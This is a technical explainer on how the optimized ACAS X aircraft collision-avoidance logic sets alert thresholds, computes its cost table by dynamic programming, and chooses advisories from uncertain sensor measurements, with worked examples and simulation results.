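The costs imply how likely an NMAC must be before an alert is worthwhile. The calculation is simplest if the system has only one chance to alert. Let p₀ be the probability of an NMAC without the alert and p₁ the probability with it. The expected cost of staying silent is p₀ times the NMAC cost. The expected cost of alerting is the alert cost plus p₁ times the NMAC cost. Alerting is cheaper when

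p₀ − p₁ > alert cost ÷ NMAC cost

With the published costs, the alert must cut the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point.

The size of this cut depends on how likely the threat is to be real and on what the manoeuvre does in each case. Suppose that a real threat always ends in an NMAC if nobody acts, and let:

- **P** be the probability that the threat is real.
- **e** be the cut in the probability of an NMAC if the threat is real.
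- **i** be the probability that the manoeuvre causes an NMAC if the threat is not real.
- **c** be the alert cost divided by the NMAC cost.

Without an alert, the probability of an NMAC is P. With an alert, it is P(1 − e) + (1 − P)i. The alert is worthwhile when the difference exceeds c:

Pe − (1 − P)i > c

Solving for P gives the threshold:

P* = (c + i) ÷ (e + i)

If the manoeuvre removes 90% of the risk from a real threat (e = 0.9) and causes an NMAC in one harmless encounter in a thousand (i = 0.001), the thresholds are:

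| Cost ratio c | Alert when the probability of a real threat exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% |
| 0.001 | 0.22% |
| 0.01 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 11% |

This simplified model uses illustrative values for e and i, allows one manoeuvre with no later changes, and treats every threat as either real or harmless. In this model, the threshold is above zero even with no penalty for alerting, because a manoeuvre can turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one. Alerting late raises the threshold. If so little time remains that the manoeuvre would remove only 30% of the risk, the threshold for c = 0.01 rises from 1.2% to 3.7%. Once e falls below c, no probability is high enough to justify an alert.

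### Base rates and false alarms

The probability P depends partly on how common real threats are, known as the base rate, and partly on the evidence in the particular encounter. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds that the threat is real = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is in a real threat than in a harmless encounter. At the threshold P*, the odds are (c + i) ÷ (e − c). If P₀ is the base rate, the system should therefore alert when

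likelihood ratio > [(1 − P₀) ÷ P₀] × [(c + i) ÷ (e − c)]

The first factor depends only on the base rate. In the second, c + i is the expected cost of alerting in a harmless encounter, and e − c is the net benefit of alerting in a dangerous one. This is the standard decision rule of signal detection theory. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the theory originated in the problem of detecting signals on radar and is the basis of alerting theory.

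In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues simulated 500,000 close encounters from the radar-based encounter model. Without a collision avoidance system, about one in 321 ended in an NMAC, a base rate of 0.31%. If c is 0.01, the evidence must be about 4 times as probable in a real threat as in a harmless encounter to justify an alert. If c is 0.1, it must be about 40 times as probable. If c is 0.001, the threshold of 0.22% is below the base rate, so the system should alert unless the evidence lowers the probability of an NMAC below that threshold.

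A low base rate also means that most alerts will be false alarms, even from a good system. The same simulations compared TCAS with an early optimized logic that had an alert cost of 0.1 and could not change an advisory after issuing it. The results per 100,000 encounters, leaving out systematic altimeter errors, were:

| Outcome | Optimized logic | TCAS version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No alert, no NMAC | 86,900 | 48,900 |
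| False alarm: alert, but the aircraft would have missed anyway | 12,800 | 50,800 |
| NMAC prevented | 288 | 293 |
| NMAC despite an alert | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| NMAC with no alert | 6.3 | 0 |
| NMAC induced by an alert | 8.5 | 3.6 |

The optimized logic raised about 44 false alarms for each NMAC it prevented, compared with about 173 for TCAS. But twice as many NMACs occurred in total with the optimized logic, so part of its advantage in alerts came from accepting more risk.

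These figures also provide a check on the threshold. An alert cannot remove more risk than exists, so P must exceed c whatever the values of e and i. With an alert cost of 0.1, the logic should alert only when it calculates at least a 10% chance of an NMAC. If its probabilities were accurate, at least 10% of its alerts would have been necessary, but only about 2% were.

The likely reason is that the early model covered only vertical motion and assumed that every encounter would lead to horizontal conflict. In the simulations, most aircraft passed well to the side of each other, and the report acknowledges that the logic over-alerted because it did not account for this. The costs set the threshold correctly, but the logic applied it to probabilities that were several times too high. The later calculation of a distribution over τ corrects this.

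### Why a sequence of decisions has no single threshold

Many earlier designs estimated the probability of a conflict and compared it with a fixed limit. The 2010 report tested three such rules:

- **Conservative:** alert as soon as the probability of a conflict without an alert exceeds the limit. Carpenter and Kuchar proposed this rule for approaches to closely spaced parallel runways.
- **Delay:** wait until no advisory would keep the probability below the limit. Lincoln Laboratory researchers proposed this in the late 1980s for TCAS III, a planned successor to the present system.
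- **Conservative delay:** wait until only one advisory would keep the probability below the limit.

None of these rules accounts for what the system would gain by waiting another second. Kochenderfer and colleagues give an example with two chances to alert. Alerting now leaves a 20% chance of an NMAC, alerting at the next step is certain to prevent one, and never alerting is certain to result in one. With an alert cost of 0.01, the expected cost is 0.21 for alerting now and 0.01 for waiting one step, so the optimal policy waits.

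The conservative rule alerts immediately, because the probability of an NMAC without an alert is 100%. The conservative delay rule also alerts immediately. With a limit of 10%, the delay rule alerts immediately too, because no advisory would bring the risk below 10%. With a limit of 30%, it waits at the first step, but it also waits at the second, because an advisory would still work, and the NMAC then happens. Changing the limit does not help, because the right decision depends on what the system will be able to do next.

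The optimized logic shows the same effect in more realistic situations. When two aircraft are in level flight, an NMAC is more likely if they are at nearly the same altitude than if they are a few hundred feet apart vertically. Yet well before the possible collision, the logic can alert when they are a few hundred feet apart but not when they are at nearly the same altitude. It delays the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, because an early advisory might have to be reversed. In their 2012 article, Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this gap in the alerting region surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. A single probability threshold could not produce the gap, since it would never trigger an alert at the lower probability without also triggering one at the higher.

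In a sequence of decisions, the system compares the expected cost of alerting now with that of waiting and then choosing the best action at every later step. Nineteen seconds into one of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's simulated encounters, the expected costs were 0.044 for "descend", 0.046 for waiting and 0.055 for "climb". The figure for "descend" includes 0.01 for the alert itself, and the other 0.034 covers the remaining risk and any later changes of advisory. Waiting had only a slightly higher expected cost than "descend" because the system could still alert a second later. One second earlier, waiting had the lowest expected cost.

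The threshold for a single decision is therefore a minimum when the system can also alert later. Waiting never has a higher expected cost than staying silent for the whole encounter, because the system can still stay silent after waiting, so an alert that is not justified as a last chance is not justified earlier either. Above the threshold, waiting may still have a lower expected cost than alerting immediately.

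It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In the 2010 report's simulations of a simple head-on problem, the three threshold rules performed similarly, with the conservative rule slightly ahead. In some conditions they did better than the optimized logic, whose coarse grid made it only approximately optimal. When flight was most predictable, the optimized logic never reduced the conflict rate below 0.6%, while the threshold rules reached zero by alerting often enough. *Hazard alerting based on probabilistic models* (2012) finds that maximizing expected utility, which is equivalent to minimizing expected cost, works better than using threshold rules when motion is highly random. The optimized logic's theoretical advantage is certain only if the model is accurate and the grid is fine enough.

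### The safety curve

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the alert cost from 0 to 1 and kept the other costs fixed. At each setting, they recomputed the logic and simulated 100,000 head-on encounters. They plotted the proportion of encounters without an NMAC against the proportion with an alert, and called the resulting plot a safety curve. When the alert cost is near 0, the logic alerts in almost every encounter and prevents almost every NMAC. As the cost approaches 1, alerts become rare and safety falls towards the level without any system.

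Developers can use the curve to set a required level of safety and choose the cost that meets it with the fewest alerts, or to set a maximum alert rate and choose the cost that gives the most safety. TCAS has no equivalent setting, so the developers had to draw its curve by varying the altitude of the encounters, which changes its thresholds. The optimized logic matched the safety of TCAS with far fewer alerts, though the encounters again favoured the optimized logic.

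The 2010 report relates such plots to the curves used in signal detection theory, which show how correct detections and false alarms rise together as a detector becomes more sensitive. Changing the alert cost moves the system along its curve, and better information raises the whole curve. In the three-dimensional experiments, using the full distribution over τ gave a better curve than using a single estimate, especially when a high alert cost kept alerts infrequent. More erratic flight lowers the curve because it makes the future harder to predict.

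If NMACs and alerts are the only events with a cost, no other policy can do better than this curve within the model. The expected cost of a policy is then

probability of an NMAC + c × probability of an alert

No policy can have the same alert rate as the optimal one but fewer NMACs, because its expected cost would be lower, and the optimal policy has the lowest expected cost by definition. For the same reason, no policy can have the same NMAC rate but fewer alerts.

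The formula also gives the maximum number of extra alerts the optimal policy accepts to prevent one NMAC at each point on the curve. With c = 0.01, that maximum is 100. Results for the robust logic described earlier roughly agree. Lowering its alert cost from 0.1 to 0.01 prevented one NMAC for about every 51 extra alerts, which is between the limits of 10 and 100 implied by the two costs.

The trade-off is harder to plot when there are more costs. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that adjusting the costs could make their logics strengthen advisories less often. Raising the cost of strengthening would probably lead to more NMACs, more first alerts or more reversals. Developers then have to balance several measures at once, and a target for safety and alerts alone no longer determines all the costs.

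### Do the costs put a price on lives?

An NMAC has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01, so 100 alerts count as much as one NMAC. This can look like an arbitrary valuation of human lives. The developers themselves describe the costs as somewhat arbitrary, which seems to support the objection.

The developers reply that the costs are settings, which people should judge by the behaviour they produce. The 2010 report accepts that designers may find relative costs hard to think about, and suggests starting from a required level of safety and working back to the alert cost that achieves it. The developers did treat the costs as settings, using alert costs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 across two reports published a year apart, which would make no sense as estimates of what an alert is worth. During later tuning, experts gave them target rates and recommendations, such as keeping reversals rare,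 and the developers changed the logic to meet them.

The reply is convincing about where the numbers come from. Any system that sometimes withholds an alert trades some risk for fewer alerts. TCAS does this through its time and distance thresholds, without specifying how much risk is accepted for each alert avoided. The optimized logic at least makes that amount explicit, so people can dispute it.

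Someone still has to decide how much safety is enough and how many alerts are too many. If the alert cost is 0.01, the developers have in effect chosen not to prevent further NMACs when each would take more than 100 alerts. This judgement also depends on the simulations being realistic. In the early optimized logic, the nominal threshold was at least 10%, but only about 2% of the alerts were necessary, so its actual tradeoff between safety and alerts differed from the one its costs implied.

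The cost function also assigns the same cost to an NMAC that the system causes as to one that it fails to prevent, although the difference matters to pilots and regulators. In the 2010 simulations, the optimized logic induced more than twice as many NMACs as TCAS, and only the general cost of an NMAC discouraged this. A separate cost for induced NMACs would be hard to add, because whether an NMAC was induced depends on what would have happened without the alert, and the state does not include that information. Developers can tell the two kinds apart only by simulating each encounter with and without the system.

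## Computing the table by working backwards from the collision

Once the developers have a model and a set of costs, a computer must find the best advisory for each of several million states. This is difficult because the cost of an advisory now depends on what the system will advise a second later, which depends on what it will advise the second after that. An encounter could unfold in too many ways to list them all. Even if only three things could happen in each second, a 40-second encounter would have about 12 billion billion possible courses.

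Dynamic programming starts at the moment the aircraft come into horizontal conflict. No decisions are left by then, so a state has a cost of 1 if it is a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and 0 if it is not. The computer uses these values to find the best advisory one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on.

### The Bellman recursion

Every step backwards uses the same formula, the Bellman recursion. Its name comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer give it in this form:

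J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_{k−1}(s′, a′), summed over all next states s′

- **k** is the number of seconds left until horizontal conflict.
- **J_k(s, a)** is the expected cost of giving advisory a in state s and then making the best choice in every later second.
- **C(s, a)** and **T(s, a, s′)** are the immediate cost and the transition probability from the Markov decision process.
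- **min J_{k−1}(s′, a′)** is the lowest expected cost in that next state, over all the advisories a′ available there.

The minimum is inside the sum because the system chooses again each second, after measuring where the aircraft have gone. The recursion starts from J_0, the cost of the final state. For conflicts beyond the 39-second horizon, the computer runs the same recursion from a starting cost of zero everywhere. Katz and colleagues describe the calculation as maximizing rewards instead of minimizing costs, which changes only the signs.

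### A worked example

A much smaller problem shows how the recursion works. Let h be the own aircraft's height above the intruder, in whole steps. (The full model measures h the other way round.) A collision occurs if h = 0 when τ = 0, and costs 1. The system has three choices each second:

| Action | Change in h, with probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1 (0.25), 0 (0.5), +1 (0.25) | 0 |
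| Climb | 0 (0.2), +1 (0.6), +2 (0.2) | c |
| Descend | 0 (0.2), −1 (0.6), −2 (0.2) | c |

Suppose that c is 0.1. One second before the conflict, if the aircraft are level with each other, waiting leaves them level with probability 0.5, so it costs 0.5. Climbing costs 0.1 for the alert, plus 0.2 for the chance that the aircraft does not move in time, or 0.3 in total. The same calculation at other heights gives the costs at τ = 1:

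| h | Wait | Climb | Descend | Best action | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Climb or descend | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Climb | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Wait | 0 |

Negative heights give the same costs with "climb" and "descend" exchanged. When two actions tie, as at h = 0, the computer needs a rule for choosing between them. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos use a fixed order of preference and suggest putting less extreme advisories first.

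The calculation for τ = 2 needs only the last column of that table. At h = 0:

wait: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.20

climb: 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.22

At h = 1:

wait: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.125

climb: 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12

The best choice is therefore to wait when the aircraft are level and to climb when the own aircraft is one step higher. This seems backwards, because without alerts a collision is more likely from h = 0 (37.5%) than from h = 1 (25%).

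The reason is that alerting now instead of a second later removes less risk per extra second of alerting at h = 0 than at h = 1. At h = 0, climbing immediately instead of waiting cuts the probability of a collision from 10% to 4%. However, the system will probably have to alert in the next second as well, so the early alert adds 0.8 seconds of alerting on average. At h = 1, climbing immediately cuts the probability from 5% to zero and adds only 0.45 seconds on average, because one second of climbing usually ends the danger. The early alert therefore removes 7.5 percentage points of risk per extra second of alerting at h = 0, and 11.1 points at h = 1. With c = 0.1, an extra second of alerting must remove at least 10 points to be worthwhile.

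These ratios also give the values of c at which the policy changes. At τ = 2 and h = 0, the system should alert if c is below 0.075. With c = 0.01, for example, the cost of waiting is 0.11 and the cost of climbing is 0.058. At h = 1, the threshold is about 0.111. The system alerts at h = 1 but not at h = 0 only if c is between 0.075 and about 0.111.

Another step back gives the policy at τ = 3, where waiting is best at every height. The complete policy for c = 0.1 is:

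| h | τ = 3 | τ = 2 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 1 | Wait | Climb | Climb |
| 0 | Wait | Wait | Climb or descend |
| −1 | Wait | Descend | Descend |
| −2 | Wait | Wait | Wait |

### Sharing probability among grid points

Heights in the example change in whole steps, but real aircraft are rarely exactly at a grid point. The 2011 model's grid has a point every 100 feet of altitude, and the computer fits continuous motion onto it in two stages.

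First, the computation replaces the normal distribution of random accelerations with five cases, a method known as sigma-point sampling. In one case, with probability 1/3, neither aircraft accelerates. In the other four, each with probability 1/6, one aircraft accelerates up or down by a fixed amount. To preserve the standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared, that amount must be 3 × √3, or about 5.2. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give it as 3, which would produce only a third of the intended variance. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) rebuilt the table from the published description and used 5.2.

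The computer then divides the probability of each case among the surrounding grid points, giving more to the closer ones. Suppose an intruder is 200 feet above a level own aircraft and descending at 500 feet per minute. One second later it is about 192 feet above. The grid point at 200 feet receives 92% of the probability and the point at 100 feet receives 8%, so the average is still 192 feet. If both vertical rates also fall between grid points, the computer multiplies the weights for the three variables and divides the probability among eight points. It doesn't have to divide the probability along the other two variables, because τ falls by exactly one each second and the advisory state has no values in between.

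### Why the table keeps every cost

The developers store the expected cost of every advisory available in each state. A table containing only the best advisory for each state would be much smaller, about 9 megabytes for the 2011 model's 8.7 million states at one byte per state.

The table stores costs because, unlike advisories such as "wait" and "climb", they can be averaged. In the worked example, suppose the own aircraft is half a step above the intruder at τ = 2. The policy is to wait at h = 0 and climb at h = 1, which does not settle what to do in between. Averaging the costs at those two points gives 0.1625 for waiting and 0.17 for climbing, so the system should wait. By the same calculation, the policy changes from waiting to climbing at h = 0.8. The stored costs can also be averaged over different values of τ, as described earlier, and over the range of possible positions when position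 measurements in flight are uncertain.

Not every advisory is available in every state, which limits the extra storage. The 23 advisory states allow 91 choices, counted in the same way as for the pilot-response models. Multiplying these 91 choices by the 9,261 combinations of altitude and vertical rates and the 41 values of τ gives 34.6 million costs. At eight bytes each, they take up 263 megabytes (of 1,048,576 bytes), the size Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos report.

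### What the policy plots show

The developers plot slices of the policy because 34.6 million numbers are too many to judge by reading. Each plot fixes the two vertical rates and the current advisory, and uses colour to show the best action for each altitude difference and value of τ. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that the plots in their 2012 article come from a highly simplified model and do not show how ACAS X behaves. The plots still help explain why an optimized policy can look strange.

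When both aircraft are level, the plot has a notch at nearly equal altitudes, which shows the delay described earlier. The worked example has the same notch at τ = 2, even though changing direction has no cost there. The notch appears in the example because an early alert does too little to justify its cost.

The notch surprised people who knew TCAS because TCAS has no such delay. Under its rules, two level aircraft at the same altitude are the clearest case for an RA. They already meet the altitude condition, and a straight-line projection puts them at the same height when they are closest. The projection doesn't account for uncertainty about which aircraft will end up higher, so waiting has no benefit under these rules.

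Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give an example of how choosing early can reduce separation. In a simulated head-on encounter, TCAS issued a climb after 4 seconds, when the own aircraft was 324 feet above a climbing intruder. Ten seconds later the gap was 141 feet, and TCAS reversed to a descent. The aircraft passed 94 feet apart vertically. The optimized logic issued its first advisory, a descent, 15 seconds into the encounter and later strengthened it, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart.

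In one million simulated head-on encounters, TCAS issued 197,315 reversals and the optimized logic issued 9,569. Waiting probably explains only part of the difference, because the optimized logic also penalizes reversals directly and the encounters again gave it an advantage.

A second odd feature, visible in the 2012 plot, is that the system issues no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision. This is because of the fixed pilot delay described earlier. The worked example has no such gap because its pilot responds immediately. If the pilot needed one second to react, an alert at τ = 1 would change nothing. At h = 0 it would cost 0.6, compared with 0.5 for waiting, so the system would not alert.

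Allowing for faster pilots shrinks this gap but does not close it. At a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, a level aircraft needs about five and a half seconds to climb the 100 feet to the edge of the NMAC zone, even if its pilot reacts at once. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model includes pilots who may respond immediately, and it still has a region close to the collision where it gives no alert. They call this an artifact of the costs and say that "clear of conflict" could mislead a pilot there. The timing and cost explanations are compatible, since the alert cost favors silence only when an alert is unlikely to help.

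An encounter is unlikely to reach this region. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated the probability that the system would give no advisory despite a more than 10% chance of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). From the worst starting point 40 seconds before horizontal conflict, that probability was 0.3%.

The third feature appears when the own aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute towards a level intruder. If it is 200 feet below the intruder with 20 seconds left, the best advisory is to descend. But in some states with less time remaining, the best advisory is to climb through the intruder's altitude, which the TCAS rules try to avoid.

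For example, suppose the own aircraft is 150 feet below the intruder with 12 seconds left. If it keeps climbing, it will pass 150 feet above. If the system tells the pilot to descend, the aircraft will climb another 125 feet during the five-second response delay and 39 more while the pilot stops the climb, which takes it slightly above the intruder. It will then descend to only about 45 feet below the intruder by the time of horizontal conflict, which is an NMAC.

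The best action also depends on what the system has already told the pilot. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos plot the policy for the same climbing aircraft two seconds after a "descend" advisory, three seconds before the pilot responds. Depending on the altitude difference and τ, the best action is to continue the advisory, cancel it, strengthen it or reverse it.

### Computing time and table size

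In their 2012 article, Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the optimization takes about 10 minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer. The resulting table takes up about 300 megabytes uncompressed. They add that this approach was not feasible when engineers first developed TCAS. The earlier research versions were of a similar scale:

| Version | Computing time | Table size |
|---|---|---|
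| 2011 head-on model | Under 1 minute | 263 MB |
| 2011 linear pilot model, vertical tables | 2.5 minutes | 151 MB |
| 2011 quadratic pilot model, vertical tables | 11.5 minutes | 560 MB |
| 2012 article | About 10 minutes | About 300 MB |

The calculation is fast because each cost depends only on the costs one second closer to the conflict. In the head-on model, each state and advisory has at most five acceleration cases, each divided among up to eight grid points, so the whole table needs no more than about 1.4 billion multiplications. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found that a computer needs to keep only the previous second's values in memory to calculate the next, which cut their memory use to 2.5% of what it had been.

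Tables that include turns are larger because horizontal motion needs more variables. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a horizontal table with seven variables and 120 million grid points. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead describes five tables, each with nearly 90 million states. Researchers have looked for ways to compress the tables because they are so large.

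### What the grid can distort

Dividing probability among grid points preserves the average position but adds uncertainty that real aircraft do not have. In the earlier example, an intruder descending at 500 feet per minute is certain to lose 100 feet in 12 seconds if neither pilot changes anything. On the grid, however, it has an 8% chance each second of dropping 100 feet and otherwise stays where it is. After 12 seconds the average drop is still 100 feet, but the standard deviation is about 96 feet. With points every 50 feet, the standard deviation would be about 65 feet.

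The extra spread makes some safe encounters look dangerous. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou measured the effect by evaluating their copy of the 2011 table on finer grids and then in simulation, which needs no grid:

| Method of evaluation | NMACs per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Grid with 50-foot and 125-foot-per-minute spacing | 4.85 |
| Grid with 10-foot and 50-foot-per-minute spacing | 2.90 |
| Simulation | 2.48–2.58 |

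The coarser grid gave almost twice the simulated rate. This error is on the cautious side, but a coarse grid can also err in the other direction. The vertical limit for an NMAC is 100 feet, and the 2011 grid has a point exactly there. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos count only separations below 100 feet, so the NMAC cost applies at a single grid point, h = 0, and a miss of 50 feet counts as only half an NMAC. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also count a separation of exactly 100 feet, so on the same grid a safe miss of 150 feet counts as half an NMAC. A finer grid reduces both errors.

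Costs that give an acceptable balance between safety and alerts on one grid may need adjusting on another. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou expected that recomputing the table on a finer grid with the same costs would make it safer, but the new tables alerted significantly less often and resulted in significantly more NMACs. The balance had shifted even though the total expected cost, which the optimization minimizes, was lower.

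When von Essen and Giannakopoulou chose new costs for each grid, the finer tables did improve. They aimed to match or beat the original table on every measure, and selected the table with the fewest NMACs. The results for finer altitude spacing, with the vertical-rate spacing unchanged, were:

| Altitude spacing (feet) | Simulated NMACs per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51–2.61 |
| 50 | 2.17–2.27 |
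| 33 | 2.08–2.18 |
| 25 | 2.12–2.22 |
| 20 | 2.27–2.37 |

Reducing the altitude spacing from 100 to 33 feet cut NMACs by about 17%. The rate rose again at 20 feet, possibly because von Essen and Giannakopoulou searched for costs separately for each grid. Refining only the vertical-rate grids made almost no difference. They recommend refining altitude first if storage is limited, since making all three grids five times finer increases the number of states from 4.8 million to 536 million. These results apply to the 2011 research model, because they did not have access to the version then in development.

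A grid must also be fine enough to capture an advisory's effect. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, designed an experimental logic that tells aircraft to speed up or slow down. The advisories change an aircraft's speed by only about 2 feet per second each second, so the researchers used 94 values for that speed, about 2 feet per second apart. To keep the problem manageable, they used only four values for the intruder's speed and lengthened the time step from 1 second to 10.

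Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, can avoid the grid. But Katz and colleagues caution in their 2025 review that such methods are often brittle and need careful tuning to produce safe logic.

Even the ranking of two tables can depend on the grid. One of von Essen and Giannakopoulou's new tables was at least as good as the original on every measure when they evaluated both on the grid with 50-foot spacing. On the finest grid, it still had fewer NMACs than the original but issued slightly more alerts. They therefore advise developers to make the final comparison between tables in simulation.

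## Choosing an advisory in flight from uncertain measurements

The table holds a cost for every advisory in every state, but the equipment on board can only estimate which state the aircraft are in. Its least accurate measurement is the intruder's bearing. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos model a TCAS antenna's error with a standard deviation of 50 feet in range and 10 degrees in bearing. For an intruder 5 nautical miles away, a 10-degree error shifts the estimated position sideways by about 5,300 feet, ten times the horizontal limit for an NMAC. The intruder's transponder reports altitude rounded to the nearest 25 feet, or 100 feet on some transponders.

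ACAS X therefore works with a belief state, a probability distribution over the states the aircraft may be in. Once per second, it goes through the same steps:

1. Measure the intruder's range, bearing and altitude.
2. Update the belief state.
3. Look up the cost of each advisory in the possible states, interpolating between grid points.
4. Average these costs, giving more weight to the more probable states.
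5. Add any online costs, which are penalties that the table does not contain.
6. Choose the advisory with the lowest total.

All the heavy computation is already in the table, so the 2011 research version needed less than a millisecond for each decision.

### Updating the belief state

The update follows Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the present probability of state s, a the current advisory and o the new measurement, the new probability of state s′ is

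b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over all present states s

The sum predicts where the aircraft may have moved in one second. O(s′, o) is the probability of getting measurement o in state s′, so multiplying by it gives more weight to states that fit the measurement. The results are then scaled to add up to 1.

Going through every state would take too long, so the 2011 version used Kalman filters, a standard tracking method that represents each estimate as a normal distribution. It took a small set of weighted samples from the horizontal estimate. For the intruder's altitude and vertical rate, it kept only the most likely values, because the developers expected little uncertainty in those values. A separate calculation tracked whether the pilot was following the advisory.

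### Averaging the costs

The fourth step uses a method called QMDP:

J(b, a) = Σ b(s) J(s, a), summed over all states s

QMDP can choose a different action from a simpler method that considers only the most likely state. In the worked example from the previous section, suppose that one second before the conflict, the own aircraft is two steps above the intruder with probability 0.55 and one step above with probability 0.45. Waiting costs nothing in the first state and 0.25 in the second, so its average cost is 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.113. Climbing costs 0.1 in both states, so QMDP climbs. The simpler method would wait, despite the 45% chance that the aircraft is in the more dangerous state.

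Like the averaging over τ described earlier, QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will vanish at the next step. It can therefore underestimate an action's expected cost but never overestimate it, because having more information cannot raise the expected cost of the best choice.

Suppose that two seconds before the conflict, the own aircraft is equally likely to be one step above or one step below the intruder. QMDP gives waiting a cost of 0.125 because it assumes that the right direction will be known a second later. If no further measurement arrives, the true cost is 0.25, twice the calculated value, though waiting is still the best choice.

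QMDP assumes that the true state will be known after the next step, whatever action is taken, so it never chooses an action to gain information. It tends to fail in problems where some actions reveal much more than others, such as when a robot could stop to read a sign before choosing a corridor. In collision avoidance, measurements arrive every second whatever the advisory, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected the method to work well.

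An exact solution that accounts for future uncertainty is usually infeasible for a problem of this size. ACAS X uses QMDP, according to Katz and colleagues. In *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, Bai, Hsu and colleagues instead used a sampling algorithm to directly solve models that include the uncertainty and need no grid.

### What sensor noise does to performance

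Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared the optimized logic and TCAS with perfect sensors and with simulated TCAS sensors, using encounters from the radar-based model:

| Logic | Sensors | NMACs per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized, distribution over τ | Perfect | 61 | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Optimized, distribution over τ | Noisy | 70 | 20.1% | 10.7% |
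| Optimized, single estimate of τ | Perfect | 37 | 40.2% | 2.6% |
| Optimized, single estimate of τ | Noisy | 34 | 39.2% | 5.3% |
| TCAS | Perfect | 154 | 46.6% | 1.2% |
| TCAS | Noisy | 143 | 50.3% | 1.2% |

With noisy sensors, the logic that used the full distribution had half as many NMACs as TCAS and 60% fewer alerts. Noise increased its NMACs by 15% and its alerts by almost three-quarters, and doubled its strengthenings. With noise, more than half of its encounters with an alert included a strengthening, compared with about 2% for TCAS. The logic that used a single estimate of τ, which ignores bearing, was even safer but alerted almost twice as often as the logic that used the full distribution.

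Noise was much more harmful in the encounters with random motion, many of which were head-on. NMACs rose from 1 to 29 per million with the full distribution and from 61 to 75 with TCAS, so the logic lost most of its relative advantage. Poor bearing measurements caused errors in its estimate of the intruder's heading, and it failed to alert when it should have.

The simulated errors were also easier to filter than real ones. They had no constant bias, and the Kalman filters assume that each error is independent of the last, but Katz and colleagues note that real bearing errors persist over time. A filter can average out independent errors, but a persistent error shifts its estimate of the intruder's position.

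The table contains nothing about sensors, so developers can in principle fit a new sensor without recomputing the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos present this as an advantage, but they also advise lowering the alert cost if a sensor is poor, which requires a new table.

### Inferring that a pilot has not responded

The belief state also includes the pilot's intentions, which the system can only infer from the aircraft's vertical rate. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer illustrate this with the encounter whose costs appeared earlier. They used the logic optimized for the quadratic pilot model, but the simulated pilot always took 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory and 3 seconds for a later one.

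- **19 seconds.** "Descend" has the lowest expected cost, 0.044 against 0.046 for no alert, so the system tells the pilot to descend.
- **20 seconds.** The aircraft has not started to descend. The system puts the probability that the pilot is responding at about one in a hundred million.
- **21 seconds.** The system strengthens the advisory to "increase descent".
- **24 seconds.** The pilot starts to descend, and the probability of a response begins to rise. It reaches 0.95 ten seconds later.
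- **34 seconds.** The system ends the advisory. The aircraft pass 441 feet apart vertically and 368 feet horizontally.

In the same encounter, TCAS first issued "descend" at 25 seconds and strengthened it at 29. This was too late, and an NMAC followed at 39 seconds.

The optimized logic had no explicit rule for strengthening an advisory when a pilot fails to respond. It strengthened this one because, with less time left and an aircraft still flying level or climbing, a faster descent had the lowest expected cost. The pilot model probably contributed to this choice, because in it a strengthening raises the chance of a response in each second from 1/6 to 1/4. In this simulation, however, the strengthening did not make the pilot respond sooner, since a pilot responding to the original advisory would also have begun at 24 seconds. It only made the descent faster and the initial acceleration stronger.

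The near-certainty at 20 seconds also depends on the formula used. The Lincoln Laboratory report on the same encounter gives almost identical costs but a response probability of 1/6 at that point. Its formula compares the latest vertical rate with what the pilot was doing one second earlier, before the advisory, so the measurement adds no information about the pilot's response. The conference paper's formula compares that rate with what the pilot may be doing now. The advisory was strengthened at the same point in the encounter with either formula.

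Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that this kind of inference may become unstable if the pilot does something the model cannot account for. Flying against the advisory would be an example, since neither pilot model includes it.

### Costs added in flight

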